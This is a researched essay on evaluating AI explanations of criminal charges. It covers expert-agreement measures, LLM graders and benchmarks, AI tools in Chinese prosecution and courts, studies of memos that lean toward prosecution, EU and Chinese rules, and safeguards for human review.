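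In one case, GPT-4 correctly predicted rioting but cited a scuffle at a hospital. According to Adhikary and colleagues, a fight is not enough to establish the elements of rioting. The experts had instead marked an allegation that a man had led a group to the hospital, where they assaulted a doctor and threatened other staff.

### When experts disagree

Expert B rejected two of the ten sets that expert A had chosen, so a lawyer's explanation does not always satisfy another lawyer. In *PROSLEX*, about 37% of cases went to a senior expert because the two experts' markings differed too much. Adhikary and colleagues measured the difference with ROUGE-L, which scores shared wording and can therefore miss legally important differences. If one expert marks "he brought it in case anyone tried to stop him" and the other marks only "he brought it in case anyone", the markings mostly overlap, but only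 the first includes the man's purpose.

For ratings and labels, researchers more often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Namazov and colleagues published every verdict in their study, including those of three language models that judged the same 30 sets of passages as expert B. These are the verdicts on sufficiency by expert B and Llama-3.1-8B:

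| | Llama: sufficient | Llama: insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Expert B: sufficient | 3 | 9 |
| Expert B: insufficient | 0 | 18 |

They agreed on 3 + 18 = 21 of the 30 sets, or 70%. Expert B answered "sufficient" 40% of the time and Llama 10%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "sufficient" in 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of cases and "insufficient" in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, which makes 58% in total. So:

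κ = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29

This is low despite the 70% agreement. A program that always answered "insufficient" would have agreed with expert B on 60% of the sets, with a kappa of 0.

The three experts who rated clarity and linking agreed much more, scoring 0.64 and 0.70 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two raters. Their ratings are therefore more trustworthy as measures of clarity and linking, but experts can agree that an explanation is clear without having checked the law it states.

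Disagreement between experts sometimes reflects a real legal dispute rather than a flaw in the test. For example, Chinese lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the variant in which the man drags the woman a few steps is robbery. If one lawyer rates an explanation 5 and another rates it 1, the average of 3 makes it look mediocre, when it is really a case for one side of the dispute. Having a senior expert settle the disagreement produces a single label but hides the dispute. It would be better to keep both ratings and the reason for each.

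### Language models as graders

The study of ten human rights cases cost thousands of euros in expert fees. A language model could grade the same explanations in minutes, but the three models tested in that study did poorly. On sufficiency, Llama had the highest kappa, at 0.29, followed by SaulLM, a legal model, at 0.19. Mistral's kappa was −0.12, slightly worse than chance. Mistral judged only one of expert A's ten sets sufficient, and that set was one of the two that expert B had rejected.

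Even when a model and an expert gave the same verdict, their reasons could differ. Where expert B saw random words, Llama read the passages as a story about a family's flat and an eviction, then gave the verdict "do not support" because they did not explicitly mention interference by the state. All three models used as graders were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

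*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on newer models. Three senior law students compared GPT-5.4's reasoning in freedom of expression cases with the court's, step by step. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers under the same instructions. The table gives the results for 22 cases, with step quality scored on a scale up to 5.

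| Prompt | Quality of steps, students | Quality of steps, models | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on the reasoning | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| Steps written by a legal expert | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| Steps drawn from the court's official guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |

The students and the models ranked the three prompts in the same order. But Raina and colleagues found that the models, though consistent, agreed only weakly with the students, and concluded that the models are not a valid substitute. In *NyayaRAG*, GPT-4o-mini's ratings followed the experts' fairly closely when averaged over many explanations. A model may therefore help a developer choose between two prompts but be a poor guide to whether a particular explanation is sound.

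The table also shows why accuracy can't replace either kind of grader. The prompt with the worst reasoning produced the highest number of correct predictions, by a single case, and a program that always answered "violation" would have been right 77% of the time.

*ChJGBench* gives the grading model the narrower task of comparing individual points of reasoning rather than rating the reasoning as a whole. The systems under test receive the facts of a Chinese case and write the court's reasoning and decision. Qwen3-Plus, the grading model, lists the main points of reasoning in this text and in the real judgment. It then labels each pair of points as equivalent, partly equivalent or not equivalent, and a fixed formula turns the labels into a score.

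Hu and colleagues checked 50 of these labels for reasoning against the majority view of three legal professionals and found a kappa of 0.70. This is far above the figures for the human rights cases, but the graders there had no reference answer when deciding whether passages justified a conclusion. Comparing two statements is easier, and Qwen3-Plus is also a stronger model. Some of the remaining disagreements arose where the generated text and the court's reasoning differed but were both legally plausible. A valid explanation can therefore score lower because the court reasoned differently, and one that repeats a court's mistake can score higher.

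On the 1,022 criminal cases, eight of the nine systems scored between 0.96 and 0.98 for naming the charge, but only between 0.64 and 0.76 for the reasoning. The two scales are not directly comparable, and the reasoning also covers matters such as sentencing. Still, the large gap suggests that the systems often name the right charge without giving all of the court's reasons.

A grader also has to notice mistakes. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 language models could detect, classify and correct errors planted in the charges, prison terms and fines of real Chinese judgments. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

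| Model | Detecting an error | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 88.0 | 64.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 86.8 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 83.1 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.1 | 44.7 |
| LawLLM-7B | 25.0 | 31.2 |

The better models usually detected errors but were much worse at correcting them. They corrected a mistaken charge fairly well but did poorly when the judgment had left a charge out. In one such case, a drunk taxi driver hit another car, then kicked and punched when police took him for a blood test. The court convicted him of dangerous driving and obstructing officials, but the altered judgment mentions only dangerous driving. Nothing in the altered text is false, so a grader has to detect the omission, as it would with an explanation that never mentions the baton.

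People also found correction hard. On a sample of 150 cases, human annotators scored 70.1 and Qwen3-Max scored 53.8. Li and colleagues say that people were substantially better overall, but the detection scores were almost equal, at 49.5 for people and 48.5 for the model. Both scores are oddly low for the easiest task. The measure averages the scores for flawed and sound judgments, so they are probably low because the sample contained only one kind, which would cap the average at 50. If so, both did nearly perfectly, and we can learn little about detection from comparing them.

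*AR-BENCH* may also make errors easier to find than they would be in practice. It often plants a wrong charge by replacing the court's reasoning with text from a similar case, so a model could find the error by noticing that the text doesn't match the facts. None of the planted errors is a faulty step that leads to the right charge, which is the error most likely to remain in an element-based explanation.

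For now, a language model can reasonably compare an explanation with a lawyer's list of points, or flag passages for a lawyer to read. The evidence does not support letting it decide alone whether a fact satisfies an element.

### A scoring sheet for each element

Several groups have begun to grade reasoning in parts. For *JPO*, a reviewer with a legal background marked each of the four steps in the reasoning traces for 400 cases as satisfactory or not. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal tasks, gives separate points for the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statute. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) turn court judgments into lists of issues, then score how many a model covers and how many it gets right. They found that reinforcement learning with these lists made models correct more often but also made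 them cover fewer issues. A grader who checked only what the models wrote would have missed the drop in coverage.

For criminal charges, these ideas suggest a sheet with a row for each element and four columns:

- **Rule:** does the explanation state correctly what the element requires?
- **Cited fact:** is the fact in the file, and does it concern the right person?
- **Inference:** does the conclusion follow from the stated rule and the cited fact?
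- **Omission:** has the explanation left out a fact, an exception or a competing rule that could change the answer?

Before reading the explanation, the expert should list the decisive facts and rules, since it is hard to notice an omission in a fluent text. Suppose a program explains the handbag case like this:

> The man is thirty, so he can be held responsible for robbery. He took a woman's handbag, which is private property, and ran off with it, so he meant to keep it. He had a baton in his belt, and Article 267 treats seizure with a weapon as robbery.

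An expert could fill in the sheet as follows:

| Element | Rule | Cited fact | Inference | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Correct | Correct: he is thirty | Sound | None |
| Object | Correct | Correct: the handbag | Sound | None |
| Conduct | Incomplete: no test for what counts as a weapon | Correct: the baton in his belt | Gap: a plain baton is not always a weapon | None |
| Mental state | Correct for the taking | Correct: he ran off with the bag | Sound | His remark about why he brought the baton |

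The explanation does not justify the robbery charge, even though the charge is right, every cited fact is true, and 13 of the 16 cells have no faults. It would fit the nightwatchman's case almost word for word, and there the charge would probably be wrong. A lawyer giving a single rating might well still choose four out of five. The marks should not be averaged, because a conviction needs every element. Adding up the faults would also mislead, because all three come from the same omission, the man's purpose in carrying the baton.

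The sheet needs an extra row for defences such as self-defence. It also needs a "cannot tell" mark for cases where the file lacks the value of the bag or proof of who took it.

Two experts should fill in the sheet separately, and their agreement should be measured with a kappa for each column. Disagreement about a cited fact probably means that one of them misread the file, while disagreement about a rule may mean the law is unsettled. The column for cited facts is the best candidate for automation. In a check of 5,000 items for *ChJGBench*, Qwen3-Plus extracted the requested detail from a legal text correctly 99.4% of the time, so a model could look up each cited fact while lawyers assess the inferences.

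## Use in courts and prosecution offices

Many prosecutors and judges already use AI tools, but they have too many cases to spend an hour on a single explanation, as an expert with a scoring sheet can. Whether a flawed explanation does harm depends on what the tools show them and how closely they check it.

### What the tools show

The best-known Chinese tool is Shanghai's "206" system, which began as a check on evidence and assists police, prosecutors and judges. A Shanghai judge told China Daily (2017) that the developers had set evidence standards for 18 charges. For homicide, they used nearly 600 major case files to draw up 30 indispensable pieces of evidence and 235 standards for verifying them. China Daily's *AI takes a look at legal evidence* (2017) reported that the system reviewed 60 cases in a month of testing and correctly identified 48 flaws. By 2019, according to China Daily,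 it had guides to collecting evidence for 102 common kinds of case. Xinhua's *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system* (2019) reported that it had helped to handle over 31,000 cases.

A checklist is useful because police can look for any item that is missing. But a complete file does not prove a charge. In the handbag case, a checklist might confirm that the file contains the woman's statement, a valuation of the bag and a record of the baton, even if nobody had asked the man why he was carrying the baton.

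The system has since moved closer to recommending outcomes. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) describes how the system compares a new case with past ones on more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him. It then recommends similar cases, suggests whether to detain the suspect and predicts the sentence. A list of similar cases is a kind of explanation, but the reader has to work out which similarities matter. Past cases could match the handbag case in the man's age, the value of the bag and the way he took it, but still be the wrong comparison because nobody in them carried a weapon.

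The same offices are now starting to use language models. 王 and 李 (2026), writing in the procuratorate's national newspaper, report that prosecutors in Shandong province began using Tongyi Qianwen (Alibaba's Qwen models) and other language models in June 2024, and demonstrated an AI-assisted platform for criminal cases in spring 2026. A Shanghai tender document, *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求*, covers a planned upgrade of the prosecutors' own language-model system and cites a national pilot plan from 2025.

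Courts in Shenzhen go further, with a system that covers case filing, document review, hearings and drafting. China Daily (2025) reported that the system had cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) reports that courts there already use AI daily to draft decisions from the parties' documents and the evidence, and that the judge must check and approve each draft.

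These accounts show that language models process criminal files and draft court documents, but not that any Chinese office relies on a program that names a charge and matches facts to each of its elements. A drafting tool could well produce such text, since judgments contain it. The only public evidence on explanations of this kind comes from research prototypes such as CECP, GLARE and LexGuard, which their developers tested on past cases.

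Tools elsewhere are no better documented in this respect. Engel and colleagues mention Legal-Chat, which Israel is introducing for its judges, and two German systems, FRAUKE and OLGA, but the German systems handle claims by airline passengers and diesel car owners. In the United States, the company ProsecutionAI advertises a tool that "prepares a first draft of potential charges" and promises to turn a day of work into an hour. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) quotes this advertisement and adds that some prosecutors' offices already report using AI to draft charging documents.

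### Memoranda that lean towards prosecution

Pulvino and colleagues tested what a prosecutor might get from a general-purpose chatbot. They took 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, and wrote a second version of each with a legal flaw, ranging from a small inconsistency to an unconstitutional search or a fact that ruled out the offence. They also varied the suspect's name and race, and used short and detailed prompts from both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer.

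GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 144,000 memoranda, each with a score out of 100 for how strongly it favored going ahead with the case. A score above 50 meant filing charges. The table gives average scores calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model.

| Prompt | Original report | Report with a severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, short | 88 | 60 |
| Prosecutor, detailed | 80 | 49 |
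| Defence lawyer, short | 85 | 69 |
| Defence lawyer, detailed | 74 | 39 |

Severe flaws lowered the scores a good deal, but the average score with the short prompts still favoured charges. Minor and moderate flaws lowered scores by about six points at most. The suspect's race changed them by less than half a point.

The scores for the original reports are weak evidence of bias, because all of these cases had led to an arrest and many may have justified a charge. Still, a prosecutor might have diverted some of them, such as the case of a pupil caught at school with a marijuana vape, which the model gave an average score of 68.5, or the theft of goods worth $13, which averaged 70.9. The scores for the defence prompts are even weaker evidence, because these prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, and a defence lawyer can expect charges without favouring them.

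In one flawed report, the model cited the "seriousness of the offense" and recommended prosecuting a man after police searched him and found crack cocaine. His only suspicious act had been handing out flyers on a public pavement, but the model did not question the search. In another case, the model noted in a memorandum for a defence lawyer that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine, but still predicted that the prosecutor would file charges. Without a drug, an element of possession is missing, but the model did not conclude that the charge would fail.

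Pulvino and colleagues found that the model recommended prosecution in 36.42% of the cases in which it had noted a legal issue. This figure is rough because they detected legal issues by searching for words such as "footage", "accused" and "weak", which can appear in a memorandum that mentions no legal issue.

GPT-3.5-Turbo is also long obsolete. The models that Lu and colleagues tested in early 2026 were far better, but they too identified cases for prosecution much more reliably than cases that prosecutors had dropped. The lean may therefore have shrunk but not disappeared, although the two studies are hard to compare because they used different tasks and legal systems.

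### Does a duty to reason like a lawyer help?

Judges must justify their decisions in terms of established legal doctrine, which limits how far they can follow their own preferences. Engel and colleagues tested whether the same duty would constrain an AI law clerk. They gave seven language models the European Court of Human Rights' own summaries of the facts in 13 cases on freedom of assembly, along with varying amounts of legal material. The models had to predict whether the court had found a violation and write its reasons. Models from the same group then graded the reasons on criteria such as accuracy, depth and use of precedent.

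The table averages the results over the seven models, with three runs of each case. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 that depends mostly on those grades.

| What the model received with the facts | Correct outcomes | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9% | 0.64 |
| The court's four-stage test | 74.9% | 0.64 |
| Relevant passages from the court's guide | 80.2% | 0.68 |
| A map of linked legal questions and precedents | 87.2% | 0.71 |
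| The passages and the map, side by side | 90.1% | 0.71 |
| An outline that combined the two | 95.6% | 0.78 |

The intervention in the second row, which comes closest to a bare duty to use doctrinal reasoning, had no measurable effect. Its gain of two percentage points is well within the range of chance, and the quality of the answers stayed the same. Engel and colleagues conclude that "all of these interventions matter", which goes further than this result supports. Material about the law did help, especially once another model had organised it around the case. For charge prediction, this suggests that an instruction to go through the elements will do little unless the program also receives the rules that define them.

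More material could also lower accuracy. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 predicted 84.7% of outcomes correctly from the facts alone, but only 53.9% when it was also given the passages from the guide.

The large gains should be read with some caution. Each model was tested on only 13 cases, so a single case changes its score by almost eight percentage points. The training data of five models may have included the decisions. The training data of the other two did not, but GPT-5, whose training data may have included them, wrote the combined outlines for those two models. The court's guide dates from 2025, so it may also discuss some of the test cases.

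Engel and colleagues also report a composite score, which shows a much steeper rise. They write that this score equals answer quality when a model receives no retrieved material, but in their published figures it is only about three quarters of answer quality. The low starting score makes the gain from retrieval look larger than it was.

Even the composite score only weakly distinguished correct outcomes from incorrect ones, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Once the models had the passages from the guide, the link between better reasoning and correct outcomes largely disappeared. A judge therefore can't treat a well-argued draft as a sign that its conclusion is correct.

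Engel and colleagues ran the experiment because they expect lawyers to write submissions designed to sway the judge's AI tool. None of their six conditions included such a submission, so the results measure agreement with the court but don't show whether the tool can resist manipulation.

### How readers respond to reasons

Wu and Lin provide the closest evidence from working prosecutors, using data from Shanghai's procuratorate and their own fieldwork. Cases handled with help from "206" took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations prosecutors made with its support and 65.6% of those made without it.

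The higher acceptance rate may mean that the recommendations were better, or that prosecutors used the system more on straightforward cases, since cases were not assigned to it at random. Judges also use "206", and a judge who sees the same predicted sentence as the prosecutor is more likely to agree with it, whether or not it is right.

In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin found evidence of anchoring: prosecutors who saw the system's recommended sentence first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the case might have warranted a different one. This finding concerns recommendations given as a number. A predicted charge with a page of reasons could have a weaker effect, because careful readers can check the reasons, or a stronger one, because hurried readers may accept them without looking further.

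Research in other settings points towards the second possibility, but it is only indirect evidence about lawyers and charges. Pulvino and colleagues conclude that even highly trained professionals tend to accept automated suggestions when contrary information is available. They cite a 1999 study of aviation tasks by Skitka and colleagues, and a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges changed their sentencing in response to a risk score. Neither study tested written legal reasons, but Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work suggesting that persuasive written explanations can make users worse at detecting errors.

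A direct test would give prosecutors the same files and the same suggested charges, attach reasons to half of the suggestions at random, and make some of the suggestions wrong. The researchers would have to report the results for right and wrong suggestions separately. Suppose that reasons raise acceptance of right charges from 80% to 90% and of wrong charges from 40% to 60%. Suppose also that 95% of the suggestions are right, and that a prosecutor who rejects a wrong charge always finds the correct one, while one who rejects a right charge never does. The share of correct final charges would then be:

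without reasons: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 79%

with reasons: 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 87.5%

Overall accuracy would rise by 8.5 percentage points, but prosecutors would approve 50% more wrong charges. An office that measured only overall accuracy would miss that increase and consider the explanations a success.

### A convincing explanation with one false step

Take the nightwatchman again, who snatches a handbag on his way home with his work baton in his belt. His statement in the file says that he carries the baton for his job. A program suggests robbery and gives these reasons:

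> The man pulled the bag from the woman's shoulder and ran, which is forcible seizure under Article 267. Police found a wooden baton in his belt. The second paragraph of Article 267 requires courts to treat seizure with weapons as robbery. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2000 interpretation, weapons include implements the state forbids individuals to carry and any other implement the offender has with him during the crime. The charge is therefore robbery under Article 263.

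One phrase is false. The interpretation covers other implements only if the offender carries them in order to commit a crime, not whenever he has them with him. To find the mistake, a prosecutor would have to make these checks:

| Step in the explanation | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He pulled the bag away and ran | The woman's statement | True |
| He had a baton in his belt | The police search record | True |
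| Seizure with weapons counts as robbery | Article 267 | Correct |
| Any implement he has with him is a weapon | The 2000 interpretation | False |
| The charge is robbery | The steps above | Follows only if the fourth step is correct |

A hurried reader will probably check the facts and the article numbers, which are easy to look up and are all correct. The paraphrase of the interpretation looks just as reliable because it gives the right court, the right year and the first half of the real rule. Even after finding the error, the prosecutor would need to go back to the file to learn why the man carried the baton, because the explanation omits his reason. If the prosecutor missed that reason, the man would probably receive a much heavier sentence.

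The same paragraph would also fit the original handbag case, where robbery is the right charge. A prosecutor who had approved it there without trouble would have even less reason to check it closely the second time.

A tool could shorten the search by quoting the interpretation next to the paraphrase. The prosecutor would then see the words "in order to commit a crime" and know what to look for. But the quotation would not show the prosecutor the nightwatchman's statement, so the tool would also need to show what the file contains on that point.

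### What the rules require

In China, the main document is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which remains in force. It encourages courts to use AI to review evidence, find laws and similar cases, and draft documents. But AI may not replace the judge's decision "in any case", however far the technology advances. AI results are for reference only, the person who decides remains responsible, and users may refuse the tool or stop using it.

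The opinions also require AI systems to be interpretable and testable. The relevant authorities may examine how a system handles data and how it helps to draw conclusions, and its abilities and limits must be described in terms users can easily understand. The opinions do not expressly entitle a defendant to learn that the court used such a system or to see its output. They address courts, not prosecutors, although tools such as "206" serve both.

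Later statements have taken the same position. In March 2026, the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the National People's Congress that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility (Caixin, *Two Sessions*, 2026). In May, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), a guide to AI agents for judges and developers, warned that agents could hollow out the core powers of judges. It was published on behalf of a research group that included the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court. The court's opinions of September 2026 address a separate issue, lawsuits over harm caused by AI (Zhao, *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*).

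The Blavatnik School of Government's *China AI Justice Atlas* reports that China has no law specifically on AI in criminal proceedings and that training is neither mandatory nor systematic. It also records a 2025 ruling by the Xiamen Maritime Court that lawyers in civil proceedings must fully disclose their use of AI. Defence lawyers in criminal cases have no comparable assurance about the tools that prosecutors use.

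Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists as high-risk those systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. A program that explains a charge to a judge element by element fits this description closely. Whether a prosecutor's tool also fits may depend on whether national law counts prosecutors as a judicial authority, though the annex separately lists some law enforcement tools, including those that assess the reliability of evidence. The Act's preamble adds that a human must make the final decision.

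From 2 December 2027, providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III must build in automatic logging and design the systems so that people can oversee them, which includes making those people aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to that date, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

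Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful account of its role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, unless other EU or national law restricts this. The article is in a different chapter from the duties on high-risk systems, so it is less clear whether the right is also delayed until December 2027.

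A defendant could use Article 86 to find out that a program had suggested a robbery charge and why the court agreed. But "the main elements of the decision" refers to the court's decision, not the program's internal process. A court could arguably comply by giving sound reasons of its own, even if the program had suggested the charge for different reasons.

Some common-law courts have set stricter limits on judges' use of AI. Guidelines from the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) in Australia state that the permitted uses of AI do not replace reading or listening to the evidence, and that judges and staff may use only approved tools for case-related work. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reported that Quebec's courts adopted guidelines under which generative AI cannot replace judicial reasoning or the assessment of evidence.

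### Is human review enough?

All of these rules depend on a person reviewing the tool's output, and it is reasonable to argue that no further safeguard is necessary. Prosecutors already check the work of police officers and junior colleagues, and judges check the work of prosecutors. In Shanghai, judges declined about a quarter of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors had made with AI support, so they were not approving them automatically.

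But a rule that leaves the decision to the judge only settles who is responsible, and doesn't ensure that she reads the nightwatchman's statement. A prosecutor who opens every source would find the false step without any special safeguard, but that takes the time the tool is supposed to save. Pulvino and colleagues expect many prosecutors to use such tools in order to give each case less attention. The proposals below are meant to direct that limited attention to the points that could change the charge.

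**Facts against the charge.** Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that models should supply arguments for and against a conclusion and let the person decide. In the nightwatchman's case, a list of facts against robbery should include his statement that the baton was for work, which the faulty explanation leaves out. The evidence for this safeguard comes from tests of models rather than of people reading the explanations. The defence-lawyer role in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* reduced wrong guilty answers for some models but not for others. A contrary fact may also appear in the text without affecting the recommendation, as in the memorandum about the negative drug test. If the tool lists only weak objections, a reader may become more confident in a wrong charge.

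When two charges are easily confused, comparing them directly may be more useful than giving a general list. The tool could state that the charge is robbery if the man carried the baton for the crime, and forcible seizure if he carried it for work. GLARE's results support this indirectly, because a language model predicted difficult charges more accurately when it had to compare similar candidates and could look up the law on them. The results don't show whether the comparison also helps a prosecutor catch a wrong charge.

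The comparison should cover every ground for the charge. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how 20 language models explain refusals under rules for welfare benefits, public housing and access to computer systems. In one example, a family had too many assets to qualify for public housing and also owned a suitable home. The model's explanation included only the assets. It was true, but a family that acted on it would have been refused again because it owned the home.

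When a refusal had several grounds, 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true ground still gave the person nothing they could act on to change the outcome. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct identified these failures no better than chance. Asking for every applicable rule in the prompt helped all the open models that had room to improve.

These were not criminal cases, but criminal cases have the same problem. If the baton in the handbag case were a police baton, a robbery charge might rest on either of two grounds: that the state forbids individuals to carry it, or that the man brought it for the crime. A defence lawyer who saw only the second ground could disprove it and still lose.

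Wu and Lin propose that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. This follows from their findings on anchoring, but they do not report a trial of it. By that stage, a judge has usually read the prosecutor's charge, which an AI tool may have shaped. The safeguard would probably help more in the prosecutor's office, before anyone has settled on an offence. Before opening the tool, a prosecutor could take a few minutes to write down a charge and the element most open to doubt. This would reduce the 23% time saving, and the prosecutor might become attached to a mistaken first view instead of the tool's answer.

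**Disclosure to the defence.** According to Wu and Lin, defence lawyers in Shanghai have no access to "206", cannot challenge its algorithms and often do not know that prosecutors are using it. This matters most when defendants plead guilty in return for leniency, as happens in 87% of Chinese criminal cases, because many of them will never have a trial at which someone tests the system's prediction. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor may show a defendant a predicted sentence of three to five years, then offer to recommend the lower end.

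Wu and Lin want the defence to have access to the tools, and object that developers' trade secrets keep the systems closed. Their fieldwork is good evidence that the two sides are unequal, though it doesn't measure how many errors disclosure would catch. A defence lawyer has the strongest motive to find a false step in an explanation, and to do so she would need the explanation and the facts the prosecutor entered, but not the program's code. Running the tool again would not be an adequate substitute for seeing the original explanation and those facts, because a language model can give different answers and explanations for identical input, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out.

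**Logging.** For the same reason, an office needs to keep the original output, along with the tool's version, the prompt, the documents it received and any changes people made afterwards. Wu and Lin found that the complexity of "206" makes it easy to pass the blame for an error between the developer, the prosecutor and the judge. With a log, the office could at least tell whether the nightwatchman's statement was missing from the input, or whether the tool received it and left it out. The office still could not tell why the model predicted robbery, since even a complete record of the model's written reasoning can omit what drove the answer.

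Keeping records also takes time. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), a study of language models in policing, links the duty to record, store and list material with extra work, when the Crown Court in England and Wales already has a record backlog of cases. However, much of the logging could be automatic, and it could provide evidence that is now lacking. If prosecutors in Shanghai entered a charge before they saw the tool's answer, reviewers could use the logs to count how often prosecutors changed the charge afterwards, and could later check how often the change was a mistake.
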